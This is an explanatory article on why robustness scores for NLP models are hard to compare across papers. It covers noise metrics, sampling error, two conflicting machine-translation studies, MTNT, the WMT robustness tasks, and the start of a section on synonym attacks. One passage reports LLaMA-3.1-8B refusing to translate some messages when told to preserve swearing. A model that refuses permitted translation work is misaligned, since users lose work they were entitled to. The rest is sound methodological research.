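# Why robustness results for NLP models are hard to compare across papers, and what shared noisy test sets change

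## What a robustness score measures and what can change it

Natural language processing (NLP) covers programs that classify, translate, summarise or respond to text. The robustness of an NLP model is how well it keeps its performance when the input changes in ways that should not change the right answer. For example, a robust booking system handles "book a flite to Boston" the same way as the correctly spelled request. Robustness matters because standard benchmarks consist mostly of well-formed sentences, while production data, the inputs that a deployed system receives from its users, contains typing errors, slang and unexpected wording.

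Most papers on NLP robustness build their own test sets. Two papers that both report "accuracy under typos" may have altered different sentences, in different ways and by different amounts. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) complained that different test sets make many robustness techniques impossible to compare.

### Clean text, noisy text and where the noise comes from

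A clean test set is the original, mostly well-formed set of test examples. A noisy test set contains errors, informal spelling or rewording, and its correct answers are also known. The easiest way to get one is with a perturbation generator, a program that creates synthetic noise by altering clean text according to fixed or random rules. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) describe a generator as a function that takes a sentence and settings and returns an altered sentence. They apply eight generators to one film-review sentence. A keyboard-slip generator turns "rare" into "rarw", an abbreviation generator turns "was" into "wuz", and a third replaces letters with digits, turning "quiet" into "qui3t".

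The rules for adding noise are more specific than a label like "typo" suggests. In Moradi and Samwald's *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), the insertion method picks a random word, skips it if it has fewer than three letters, and never inserts a character at the first or last position. The misspelling method changes only words that appear in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Such rules affect the noise rate, the share of words or characters altered. A generator set to 15% may alter much less than that in a text full of short words.

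Human-written noise comes in three forms. Naturally noisy text is whole text kept as users wrote it, such as a forum comment with "wow" stretched into "woooooooo" for emphasis. Harvested errors are real misspellings that researchers collect from one source and insert into clean text. Sengupta and colleagues took theirs from a public list and got "book a flite from San Jose to NYC". Elicited noise is what annotators write on request. An annotator asked to abbreviate the same sentence might end it with "2 NYC".

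These names vary between papers. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call harvested errors "hybrid" and note that an earlier, influential classification called them "natural". A reader who sees "natural noise" in a title therefore has to check which kind it is.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on examples of one task. Sub-word tokenization splits text into pieces from the model's vocabulary, so a misspelled or capitalised word often breaks into more pieces, and less common ones, than the usual form. Accuracy is the share of examples a model gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of what the model marked that was correct) and recall (the share of what it should have marked that it found). BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

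### Four scores from one experiment

Take $n$ clean examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, let $x'_i$ be the noisy version of $x_i$, and let $f$ be the model. The bracket below equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy $C$ and noisy accuracy $N$ are then

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i] \qquad N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i]$$

and two measures of loss follow from them:

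$$\text{absolute drop}=C-N \qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{C-N}{C}$$

Adversarial attacks, in which a program tries one alteration after another against a particular model until the answer goes wrong, usually come with an attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{inputs right when clean and wrong after the attack}}{\text{inputs right when clean}}$$

Suppose model A falls from 90 to 81 and model B from 60 to 53.

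| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 | 9 points | 10% |
| Model B | 60 | 53 | 7 points | 11.7% |

If model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on noisy text and model B's falls from 60% to 53%, B has the smaller absolute drop (7 points against 9), but A has the smaller relative drop (10% against about 12%) and the higher noisy accuracy. Two papers can therefore disagree about which model is more robust because they use different metrics, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake. If the task had only two possible answers, the comparison would favor A more strongly. Guessing would score about 50%, so B would have lost 7 of its 10 points above chance, and A only 9 of its 40.

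In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) measured one model's accuracy at 71.8% on clean voice-assistant requests and another's at 62.4%. Typos lowered the first model's accuracy by 11.7 points and the second's by 1.3. Subtracting these drops gives noisy accuracies of 60.1% and 61.1%, so the two models were almost equally accurate on requests with typos, even though the first model's drop was nine times as large.

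A model can also perform poorly even if its accuracy doesn't drop. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% of PopQA trivia questions correctly both before and after they were altered. Meta's Llama 3 lost four percentage points on the same questions but still answered 33% correctly.

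Relative drop has its own problems when it is calculated for each question and then averaged. Ackerman and colleagues show that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while the reverse improvement counts as minus 700%. Relative drop is also undefined when the model got the clean question wrong and some altered version right. They propose instead Cohen's *h*, a symmetric measure of the distance between two proportions, which can be read with or without its sign. Gains and losses on single questions cancel in average accuracy but not in the unsigned measure. On PopQA, surface changes such as typos and odd capitals lowered Llama 3's accuracy by five points and paraphrases lowered it by three, yet the unsigned measure is larger for paraphrases (0.15 against 0.12). *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds a count of changes in both directions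 because of this cancellation.

Attack success rate depends on the denominator. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) counts only predictions that were correct on clean input. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) defines the rate as the percentage of attacks that cause a misclassification, and its definition doesn't state that condition. If an attack skips inputs the model already gets wrong, attack success rate equals relative drop. Dividing by all inputs instead gives absolute drop, which would swap the order of models A and B.

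I would not conclude from this that metrics always disagree.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) measures robustness mainly by the consistency of a model's outputs, and reports similar trends with every other metric it tested. Noisy accuracy, absolute drop and relative drop must rank two models identically if the models have the same clean accuracy. The rankings can differ only when the clean accuracies differ, as they usually do when a reader compares results across papers.

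### Choices that differ from paper to paper

The metric is only one of the decisions behind a score.

- The source data sets how much the noise can hurt. Sengupta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on flight enquiries (ATIS) and on voice-assistant commands (SNIPS). It scored about 98% on clean text from both, but 77.8% on paraphrased ATIS and 98.5% on paraphrased SNIPS.
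- Some kinds of noise cost far more than others. Moradi and Samwald's BERT classified 90.4% of clean questions correctly, 77.4% after letter insertions and 58.4% after common misspellings.
- A higher noise rate usually lowers the score. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found this for the overall accuracy of all six models it tested on French text, although one of them lost less to heavy keyboard typos than to light ones.
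- Exempting words from change tends to keep the score up, above all when they carry the answer. Sengupta and colleagues told annotators to leave slot values, such as city names, alone.
- Missing label checks tend to push the score down. Noisy tests assume label preservation, meaning that an altered example keeps its original correct answer; where it does not, a model can lose credit for a sensible reply.
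- The metric can hide or expose the damage. Misspellings moved Sengupta and colleagues' intent accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, while F1 for finding slot values in ATIS fell by 8.6.
- Training seeds, the random starting numbers of a training run, move the score up or down by luck. Sengupta and colleagues averaged three runs.
- Noise that a program searches for against the model gives lower scores than random noise, and how much lower depends on the constraints on the search.

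Claims that an alteration preserves the correct label deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, cite work in which a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving alterations either changed the correct answer or made human raters disagree about it. Moradi and Samwald treat most character-level changes as safe but warn that changes to whole words can alter the meaning, and recommend monitoring those examples.

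Tests can also differ in several of these choices at once, which makes it hard to attribute a gap in scores to any one of them. Moradi and Samwald's misspelling method seems to replace every word it finds on its list, whereas the insertion method picks a word at random, so part of the gap between 77.4% and 58.4% may come from the noise rate rather than the kind of error. In *Brittlebench* (2026), paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes helped, while typos and spacing changes lowered scores by several points. Ackerman and colleagues, however, concluded that paraphrases did more damage than surface changes. The two papers used different models, data and paraphrases, and the published scores don't show which difference is responsible. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) notes that a typo generator other than its own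 might give different absolute performance levels.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even with every choice held fixed, a score from a finite test set is an estimate. The test questions are one draw from a much larger pool of questions that the authors could have used. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

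$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval as $p\pm1.96\times SE$.

Sampling error is large enough to make some rankings unreliable. On Moradi and Samwald's question-classification test, the model ELMo ranks last of four on clean text but first after letter insertions, scoring 80.4% against the runner-up's 79.2%. The test set has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a lead of 1.2 points could easily be chance.

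For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}$. A paired comparison does better. It takes the difference $d_i$ on each example first, and then computes

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d)=\mathrm{Var}(s_1)+\mathrm{Var}(s_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1,s_2)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores on an example. Hard examples tend to be hard both times, which makes the covariance positive and the error smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to exams: a student who scores 60% on last year's paper may only have had easier questions than one who scores 50% on this year's, whereas the same gap on the same paper is better evidence. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% need a gap of about 11 points to pass the usual significance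 test without pairing, and about 8 with it.

The natural comparison in robustness work is between an example and its own noisy version. A control set makes this possible because it contains the clean versions of exactly the examples in the noisy test set. Sengupta and colleagues' annotators could not find a workable alteration for every request, and the abbreviation set for ATIS has 99 requests where the full test set has 893. Without a control set, comparing scores on the 99 noisy requests with scores on the full 893 would mix the effect of abbreviations with any difference in difficulty between the two groups.

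Suppose model A answers 180 of 200 examples correctly when they are clean and 162 when they are noisy. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the drop is 9 points with a standard error of 3.5. If the results for each example show that noise made 20 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers correct, the paired standard error is 2.3 points, and the 95% interval shrinks from roughly 2–16 points to 5–13. Model B's drop would have a similar standard error, so the two-point gap between A's drop and B's could well be chance with only 200 examples.

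Two models can also be compared as a pair, but only if they answered the same noisy examples and someone kept the individual answers. When each paper generates its own noisy test set, readers can't make this paired comparison. They have to use the unpaired error, which is wider, and the papers also differ in how they made the noise.

When a test set contains several noisy versions of each sentence, the simple formula gives too small a standard error because it treats, for example, ten misspelled copies of one question as ten independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this problem for paraphrases by resampling whole questions together with all their versions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for such grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

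## Machine translation: two studies that disagreed, and a shared test of noisy Reddit text

Real misspellings take work to collect, but a program can generate unlimited artificial ones. Developers of translation systems would save a lot of effort if training on artificial typos also made models better at translating text with real misspellings. Two studies tested this for translation from German, French and Czech into English, using the same collection of TED talks, and reached opposite conclusions.

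### Synthetic noise that did not help with real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three neural translation models. The first, char2char, reads and writes single characters. The second, Nematus, uses sub-word pieces. The third, charCNN, keeps whole words as its units but computes each word's representation from its letters with a convolutional network, whose learned filters respond to short letter patterns. Belinkov and Bisk used existing trained versions of char2char and Nematus, and trained charCNN themselves on the talks.

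Their perturbation generator produces four kinds of synthetic noise, shown here on the word "noise":

- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters once per word ("nosie"). It never moves the first or last letter, so words of fewer than four letters stay as they are.
- Mid shuffles all the letters between the first and the last ("nisoe"), again only in words of at least four letters.
- Rand shuffles the whole word ("iones").
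- Key replaces one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

They also compiled lists of real errors. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. If a word in the talks had a listed misspelling, they replaced the word with it, choosing at random when there were several.

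Models trained on clean text did badly on all of it, as these BLEU scores show:

| Source language and model | Clean | Swap | Key | Rand | Harvested errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 17.42 |
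| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 1.50 | 10.20 |

Key altered every word, while the lists of real misspellings covered only 40% to 51% of the words in the test talks. This difference in noise rate explains part of the gap between the columns, so the better scores on harvested errors don't show that they are the mildest condition.

An ordinary spell checker recovered some of the loss in German but none in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk ran the talks through Google Translate and its spell checker, accepting the first suggestion for each error. The German score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with harvested errors and rose to 25.0 after correction. The Czech score fell from 26.5 to 12.3, and correction lowered it further, to 11.2. The Czech checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, and the first was evidently often wrong.

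They then retrained charCNN on noisy text. For each kind of noise they made one altered copy of the whole training set and used it in place of the clean one. For mixtures, they picked one kind of noise at random for each sentence. These are the results for German:

| Noise in the training text | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Harvested errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
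| Rand | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Harvested errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Rand and Key | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Rand and harvested errors | 32.37 | 32.40 | 32.11 | 4.77 | 33.00 |
| Key and harvested errors | 30.39 | 13.51 | 1.53 | 32.23 | 33.46 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

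A model trained on fully shuffled words could also translate words with one pair of letters swapped, but not words with keyboard typos. A model trained on a mixture of shuffled words and keyboard typos (Rand and Key) handled every kind of synthetic noise but scored only 15.59 on natural errors, 1.6 points above the model trained on clean text. The same mixture raised the score by 1.3 points in French and lowered it by 1.5 in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that only models trained on natural errors could translate natural errors reasonably well. The model trained on a mixture of Rand, Key and natural errors had the best average score.

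The high scores after training on harvested errors warrant some caution, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list covers 1,344 words with about 2.5 misspellings each, roughly 3,400 in all. The training talks have about 4 million German words, of which 37% received a misspelling, so the average misspelling on the list occurred more than 400 times in training. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap and checked that it did not reduce the share of unseen words in the test. Still, the model may have memorised particular misspellings without getting better at handling misspellings in general.

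They also sorted about 40 of the German errors by hand. In 34% the writer had spelled a word by its sound ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem"), and in 32% a letter was missing ("erfaren" for "erfahren"). None of their four generators leaves out a letter.

### Synthetic noise that did help

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added letter deletion to the training noise. Their generator left each word in the training text unchanged with a probability of 60%. With a probability of 10% each, it deleted a character ("whle" for "whale"), inserted one ("wxhale"), replaced one at random ("whalz") or swapped two neighbours ("wahle"). The generator made these choices again on each pass through the data, so the model saw the same sentence with different errors. The model was a transformer with a convolutional network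 that read the letters of each source word. They used harvested errors only for testing.

When every German word with a listed misspelling was misspelled, this training raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. On clean German talks, it lowered BLEU from 34.20 to 33.53.

Karpukhin and colleagues also varied the noise rate in the test. The table gives the share of words actually altered, followed by the change in BLEU from training on synthetic noise.

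| Rate requested | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, −0.67 | 0%, +0.33 | 0%, −0.39 |
| 6.25% | 2.4%, +0.22 | 3.3%, +1.15 | 1.6%, −0.12 |
| 25% | 9.7%, +3.39 | 13.5%, +3.59 | 6.1%, +0.60 |
| 100% | 39.4%, +10.85 | 53.7%, +7.95 | 24.5%, +2.27 |

The widely quoted gain of almost 11 points was measured on text with errors in 40% of words. With errors in 2.5% of words, the gain for German was 0.22 points.

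To see which kind of noise mattered, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with each of four kinds alone, and then with all but one. They tested the models at the maximum rate of harvested errors. The score was 12.49 without training noise and 23.34 with all four kinds.

| Kind of noise | BLEU when used alone | BLEU when left out | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 | 8.38 |
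| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 | 4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 | 3.11 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 | 0.27 |

Deletion was the most useful kind of noise in both comparisons. They conjecture that deletions and insertions change the distance between letters, which forces the letter filters to tolerate shifted patterns. However, a single kind of noise altered 10% of the training words and the full set altered 40%, so the rise from 17.39 to 23.34 may reflect the amount of noise as well as its variety. The kinds of noise also interact. Substitution slightly lowered the score when used alone, but leaving it out of the mixture lowered the score by 3 points.

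### Why the two studies could disagree

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success to the right kinds and amount of noise, and stress that the earlier study had no deletions or insertions. This explanation fits well with the drop in performance when deletions were removed from training, and with the hand count in which a third of the German errors were missing letters. But their ablation has no model trained on substitutions and swaps together, which would have been the closest match to the earlier study's training noise.

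The studies also differed in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement. Under Rand and Key, Belinkov and Bisk altered practically every word of the training text, whereas the later study left 60% of the words clean. Belinkov and Bisk made one fixed noisy copy, while Karpukhin and colleagues drew new errors on every pass. Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN used a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, and the later model was a transformer. Neither paper reports training either model on the other study's noise, which would have separated the effect of the noise from the effect of the architecture.

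The tests also differed, although they looked alike. Both papers name the same Wikipedia collection as their source of French errors and the same learners' essays for Czech, and in the maximum condition both replaced every word for which they had a misspelling. The next table compares figures from the two papers, which neither paper does. It shows relative drops in BLEU for models trained on clean text and tested on harvested errors.

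| | Words altered, Belinkov and Bisk | Words altered, Karpukhin and colleagues | Relative drop, charCNN | Relative drop, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 40% | 39% | 60% | 63% |
| French | 41% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Czech | 51% | 25% | 61% | 39% |

The transformer lost much less BLEU than charCNN in Czech and more in French, but its test also had a smaller share of altered words in Czech and a larger share in French, so the scores alone don't show which model is more robust. In German, the shares are almost equal and so are the losses, even though German is the only language for which the named error sources differ, with only Belinkov and Bisk adding learners' texts. The papers don't explain why similar error lists covered half of the Czech words in one study and a quarter in the other. The two groups may have split the text into words differently or matched it against the lists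 by different rules.

### MTNT: comments as people wrote them

Both studies inserted errors into polished talks. Michel and Neubig (2018) argued that this misses most of what is unusual about language on the internet. They built MTNT (Machine Translation of Noisy Text), a test set of naturally noisy comments from the discussion site Reddit, which professionals translated between English and French and between English and Japanese.

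Most Reddit comments are ordinary, so Michel and Neubig had to find the noisy ones automatically. They first discarded comments that contained links, came from bots or were in the wrong language. An English or French comment then had to contain at least one word that was absent from a large body of standard translation training data. Next, a simple language model trained on the same data estimated how probable each line of the comment was. They kept a comment if at least one of its lines scored lower than 99% of the standard sentences. They then removed comments at both ends of the remaining range of scores, which got rid of things like pictures made of characters. They sent 15,000 random comments per language to translators, along with the title of each discussion. Because the translations varied in quality, they filtered the test sets by hand, which left about 1,000 sentence pairs in each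 direction. The rest became training and validation data.

This procedure finds text that differs from the standard training data, through misspelling or in other ways. For example, a correctly spelled comment full of gaming terms could pass both filters.

A spell checker found 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in the English test comments, against 0.2 in a standard news test set. The comments also had more grammar errors, emojis and swear words. Michel and Neubig's English-French model scored about 33 BLEU on two established test sets and 21.77 on MTNT. Fine-tuning on 36,058 training examples from Reddit raised the MTNT score to 29.73. For French-English, fine-tuning raised the score from 23.27 to 30.29.

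These comparisons can't show how much the noise hurt translation quality, because MTNT has no control set and the news sets differ from it in topic, style and sentence length as well as spelling.

Michel and Neubig thought that translating noisy Reddit text was more than ordinary domain adaptation, meaning adjustment to a new topic or style, because the same word also appears in many spellings and the grammar is inconsistent. As evidence, they show that the fine-tuned model still fails on hard comments. One French commenter wrote that they missed sulking in the underground ("faire la gueule dans le métro") and asked whether that was bad. The model produced "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" But the French comment contains no misspellings. The model failed on a colloquial idiom, so more training on typos would not have prevented the error.

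Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their training noise on MTNT. The English-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. They called the finding preliminary because they had not explored many noise recipes, and suggested that social media text is difficult mostly because of its style. For example, French commenters shorten "catholique" to "catho" by convention, and random changes to one letter don't prepare a model for a word that has lost half its letters.

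The kind of noise training that worked on the TED talks addresses accidental misspellings rather than deliberate choices, such as writing "tbh" for "to be honest", stretching a word for emphasis or adding an emoji.

The style explanation is plausible, but the noise rate might also explain much of the null result. In the German TED test with 2.4% of words altered, close to the rate of spelling errors in MTNT's English comments, the same training raised the score by only 0.22 BLEU. In the French test, with 3.3% altered, it raised the score by 1.15. Changes of half a point up or down on MTNT are therefore not far from what we would expect from the TED results, even if style made no difference. The comparison is rough because a spell checker's count is not a rate of inserted errors.

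*PheMT* (2020), a later dataset, isolates one phenomenon at a time by pairing each original sentence with a version in which only that phenomenon has been normalised. The difference in BLEU between the two versions measures the phenomenon's effect. For abbreviated nouns, writing out the abbreviation changed the scores of five models by between −0.2 and +0.7. All five models scored below 15 on both versions, so the abbreviations accounted for only a small part of the low scores.

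### The WMT shared tasks of 2019 and 2020

MTNT also became the basis of a 2019 competition on robustness at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In this kind of competition, called a shared task, organisers set the rules and release a test set without the answers, teams submit their outputs, and the organisers score all of them in the same way. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 submissions from 11 teams.

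The organisers collected new Reddit comments using the MTNT procedure, between 1,111 and 1,401 for each translation direction, and had professionals translate them. Teams in the constrained track could train only on specified data, which included the MTNT training set, while teams in the unconstrained track could use any data. The organisers compared the systems in each track separately. They computed BLEU with a standard script and asked professional translators to rate each output and the reference translation from 1 to 100.

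This setup removes the problems that separated the two TED studies. Every team in a given direction translated the same comments, so a higher score could not come from an easier test or a lower noise rate. A common dataset also gets more scrutiny. A team from Charles University in Prague noticed that MTNT's validation sentences were in alphabetical order starting from "Y", so they were not a random sample. The test set did not have this fault.

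Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in all four directions. It scored 47.93 in French-English, against 25.6 for the organisers' baseline, and 16.41 in Japanese-English, against 5.8. BLEU scores and human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each direction. In English-Japanese, however, the translators rated the system from NTT, a Japanese company, highest. Li and colleagues found that its output was somewhat more colloquial, which suited the comments.

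A lead of 22 points over the baseline sounds like a large advance in handling noise. The teams' own measurements suggest that most of it came from elsewhere:

| Change to the system | Team | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a large amount of filtered text from other domains | Johns Hopkins University | 5.8 |
| Removing badly matched sentence pairs from the training data | Naver Labs Europe | more than 5 |
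| Marking each training sentence with its domain | Baidu and Oregon State University | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on MTNT | Charles University | about 2 |
| Fine-tuning on MTNT | NTT | 1.2 into Japanese, −0.3 into English |
| Copying emojis and similar symbols with placeholders | NTT | 0.7 into Japanese, 1.4 into English |

Only the last row concerns a feature of noisy text. Charles University's base model, trained without any Reddit comments, already scored more than 10 points above the baseline, a small recurrent network of the kind Michel and Neubig had used. So the largest part of the progress came from better translation in general, through newer architectures and more or cleaner data. Adaptation to Reddit added a few points. However, the gains were measured from different starting systems, so adding them up would not give an exact breakdown of the 22 points.

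The attempts to handle noise directly showed little clear benefit. Carnegie Mellon University's model rewrote each noisy sentence in clean language before translating it, but the improvement seems to have come from the extra training data made for the purpose. The German institute FOKUS randomly omitted and doubled letters in its Japanese-English training data and came last of five, only 0.6 points above the baseline. Its system differed from the others in many ways, so this result isn't a fair test of the added noise.

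*Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) describes the winning entries. The team submitted both a single model and a combination of several for each direction, and the combinations took first place. They added labelled noisy copies of the training sentences, converted all text to lower case and recorded capital letters separately. These methods are harder to judge because, as Li and colleagues note, there are no detailed measurements of what each part contributed. Li and colleagues did find that the system was clearly better than its rivals at words written in capitals, so at least this one kind of noise handling appears to have helped. It was also better at words that occurred rarely or never in the MTNT training data, which it could not have learned from fine-tuning on Reddit.

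Li and colleagues recommended that later tasks separate noise from the shift in domain, perhaps by controlling which noise goes into the test. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a second task that instead tested domain diversity, using comments by Wikipedia editors, new Reddit comments and transcripts of sentences that volunteers had read aloud. The language pairs were English-German and English-Japanese. In the first phase, teams translated the test sets without knowing what domains to expect. In the second, they received about 10,000 training examples from one of the test domains.

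The organisers chose Wikipedia comments that would be hard to translate. They ran a translation model on 17,000 comments, many of them toxic, and favoured those whose translations suggested a serious error, such as a lost name or a reversed sentiment. Scores on this set therefore measure performance on difficult cases. The organisers admit that the set may be unfairly hard for systems similar to the one they used to select it.

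Three raters scored 400 translations per system and test set on a scale from 1 to 5. They also marked catastrophic errors, which change the meaning in a way that could have, for example, legal or health consequences. They found such errors in about half or more of each system's translations of Wikipedia comments, but also in 23% of the professional reference translations. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters misunderstood the instructions and marked insults that were already in the original.

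BLEU predicted human scores less reliably than in 2019, with correlations ranging from 0.52 to 0.97 depending on the test set. On Japanese-English Reddit comments, a commercial online system tied for first place on BLEU but received the lowest human score. The organisers tested differences between systems for significance and let systems share a rank when the difference could be due to chance. Papers with their own test sets often omit this precaution.

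Only two teams, Naver Labs and the French laboratory LIMSI, worked specifically on robustness. Both added synthetic noise to their training data. Specia and colleagues report that this did not succeed, although they also mention that Naver found it useful for noisy input. Another team reported that its ordinary system did better on the noisy test sets than on the standard news test. Only Naver Labs took part in the second phase, where adaptation again helped. The extra examples raised its BLEU score on Reddit comments from 13.3 to 15.3 into English and from 16.2 to 18.4 into Japanese. Its English-Japanese score on the Wikipedia comments rose even more, from 22.5 to 25.4, although the Japanese examples came from Reddit. The model may have learned something about informal comments in general.

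Scores from 2019 and 2020 can't be compared directly, even for Reddit. The organisers collected new comments for 2020 to keep the test blind, so a lower score that year might only mean that the comments were harder.

### Later tests: a control set, and rules for translators

*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) supplies the control set that MTNT lacks. Bawden and Sagot selected English Reddit comments for their non-standard language, normalised each one by hand and had professionals translate them into five languages. GPT-4 was clearly ahead of the other systems in the first evaluation. Public comments make the test easy to share, but Bawden and Sagot warn that GPT-4 and other systems may have seen them during training, so the result should not be read as a general ability.

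Newer models may have made the question that divided the two TED studies outdated. Those studies trained their models from scratch on between 120,000 and 235,000 sentences. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) used the same noise generator and the same sentences for every model, and altered from 10% to 100% of the words. It scored the translations with COMET, a trained metric that compares a translation's meaning with that of the source and a reference, and fitted a line to the decline in score. The slope of that line estimates how much a model's score would fall if every word contained an error.

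On clean English-French text, an older single-pair model from the OPUS project scored 87.7 and GPT-3.5 scored 88.8. According to the fitted line, if two letters were swapped in every word, the OPUS model would lose 71 points and GPT-3.5 only 4.5. The open models NLLB and Tower would lose about 22 and 19. None of the open models used any technique designed for robustness. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B are both multilingual and about the same size, yet NLLB-1.3B held up almost as well as a larger version of itself, while M2M-1.2B lost nearly as much as the OPUS model.

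Peters and Martins also found that models that withstand synthetic errors translate social media text better. This doesn't contradict the null result on MTNT, because the researchers in that study changed only the training noise, whereas GPT-3.5 and the OPUS model differ in almost everything, including how much informal text they were trained on. Such a ranking may not hold for the messages that a deployed translation service receives.

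Even when every system translates the same source text, the results depend on how the reference translators handled slang. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the translation instructions for four test sets of user-written text. The instructions all require translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differ on style. RoCS-MT translators write out most abbreviations and remove stretched letters and emphatic capitals, while translators for PFSMB, a French-English set, keep the informality, so "ouiii" becomes "yesss". The instructions for these two sets agree on only 5 of 12 phenomena.

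Prompt instructions affect scores considerably. Nishimwe and colleagues prompted Google's language model Gemma-2-9B with the rules of different test sets. The rules of the three more permissive sets raised its score on each of those sets and lowered it on RoCS-MT, with the largest drop under PFSMB's rules. In MMTC, a set of French tweets, many messages begin with a list of user names. Gemma left the names out by default, while NLLB mostly copied them. NLLB led the general-purpose language models on this set by up to 10 COMET points, but when instructed to keep the names, Gemma gained about 9 points and caught up. The original gap therefore reflected whether a model copied user names rather than how robust it was.

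Refusals distort scores in a similar way. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8% of the messages in some sets when prompted to preserve swearing, and an empty output scores zero.

MTNT was not among the four sets because its creators published no details of the instructions to their translators. Nishimwe and colleagues describe a later version, for which another group used GPT-4 in 2023 to clean up the reference translations. That group assumed that a robust system should turn noisy input into clean output. A system that carries slang over into the other language may match the original references but score lower against the cleaned ones, so papers that report results on MTNT need to state which references they used.

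When a test is not meant to measure style, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using several reference translations with different degrees of formality, or a metric that needs no reference. Scores from the reference-free metric they tried, COMET-Kiwi, varied less with the instructions but were still lower for very informal translations. In *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, Bawden and Sagot (2025) added alternative references to the RoCS-MT test set and corrected some of its normalised comments and translations. Because of the corrections, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

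## Synonym attacks: a ranking that reversed under equal rules

The translation studies fixed their noise before running any model on it, whereas an adversarial attack tailors its alterations to one model. The attack's success rate depends on both how well it searches for alterations and which alterations it is allowed to use, and these two factors are easily confused. For example, TextFooler and GeneticAttack both replace words with synonyms. TextFooler had the higher published success rates, but GeneticAttack's search found more successful alterations when both attacks had to follow the same rules.

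### How a synonym attack works

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four parts. The goal defines success, usually as any wrong answer. The transformation generates substitutes for a word. Constraints rule out substitutes that change the meaning or break the grammar, and the search determines which words to replace. The paper introduces a software package of the same name that lets users change one part and keep the others.

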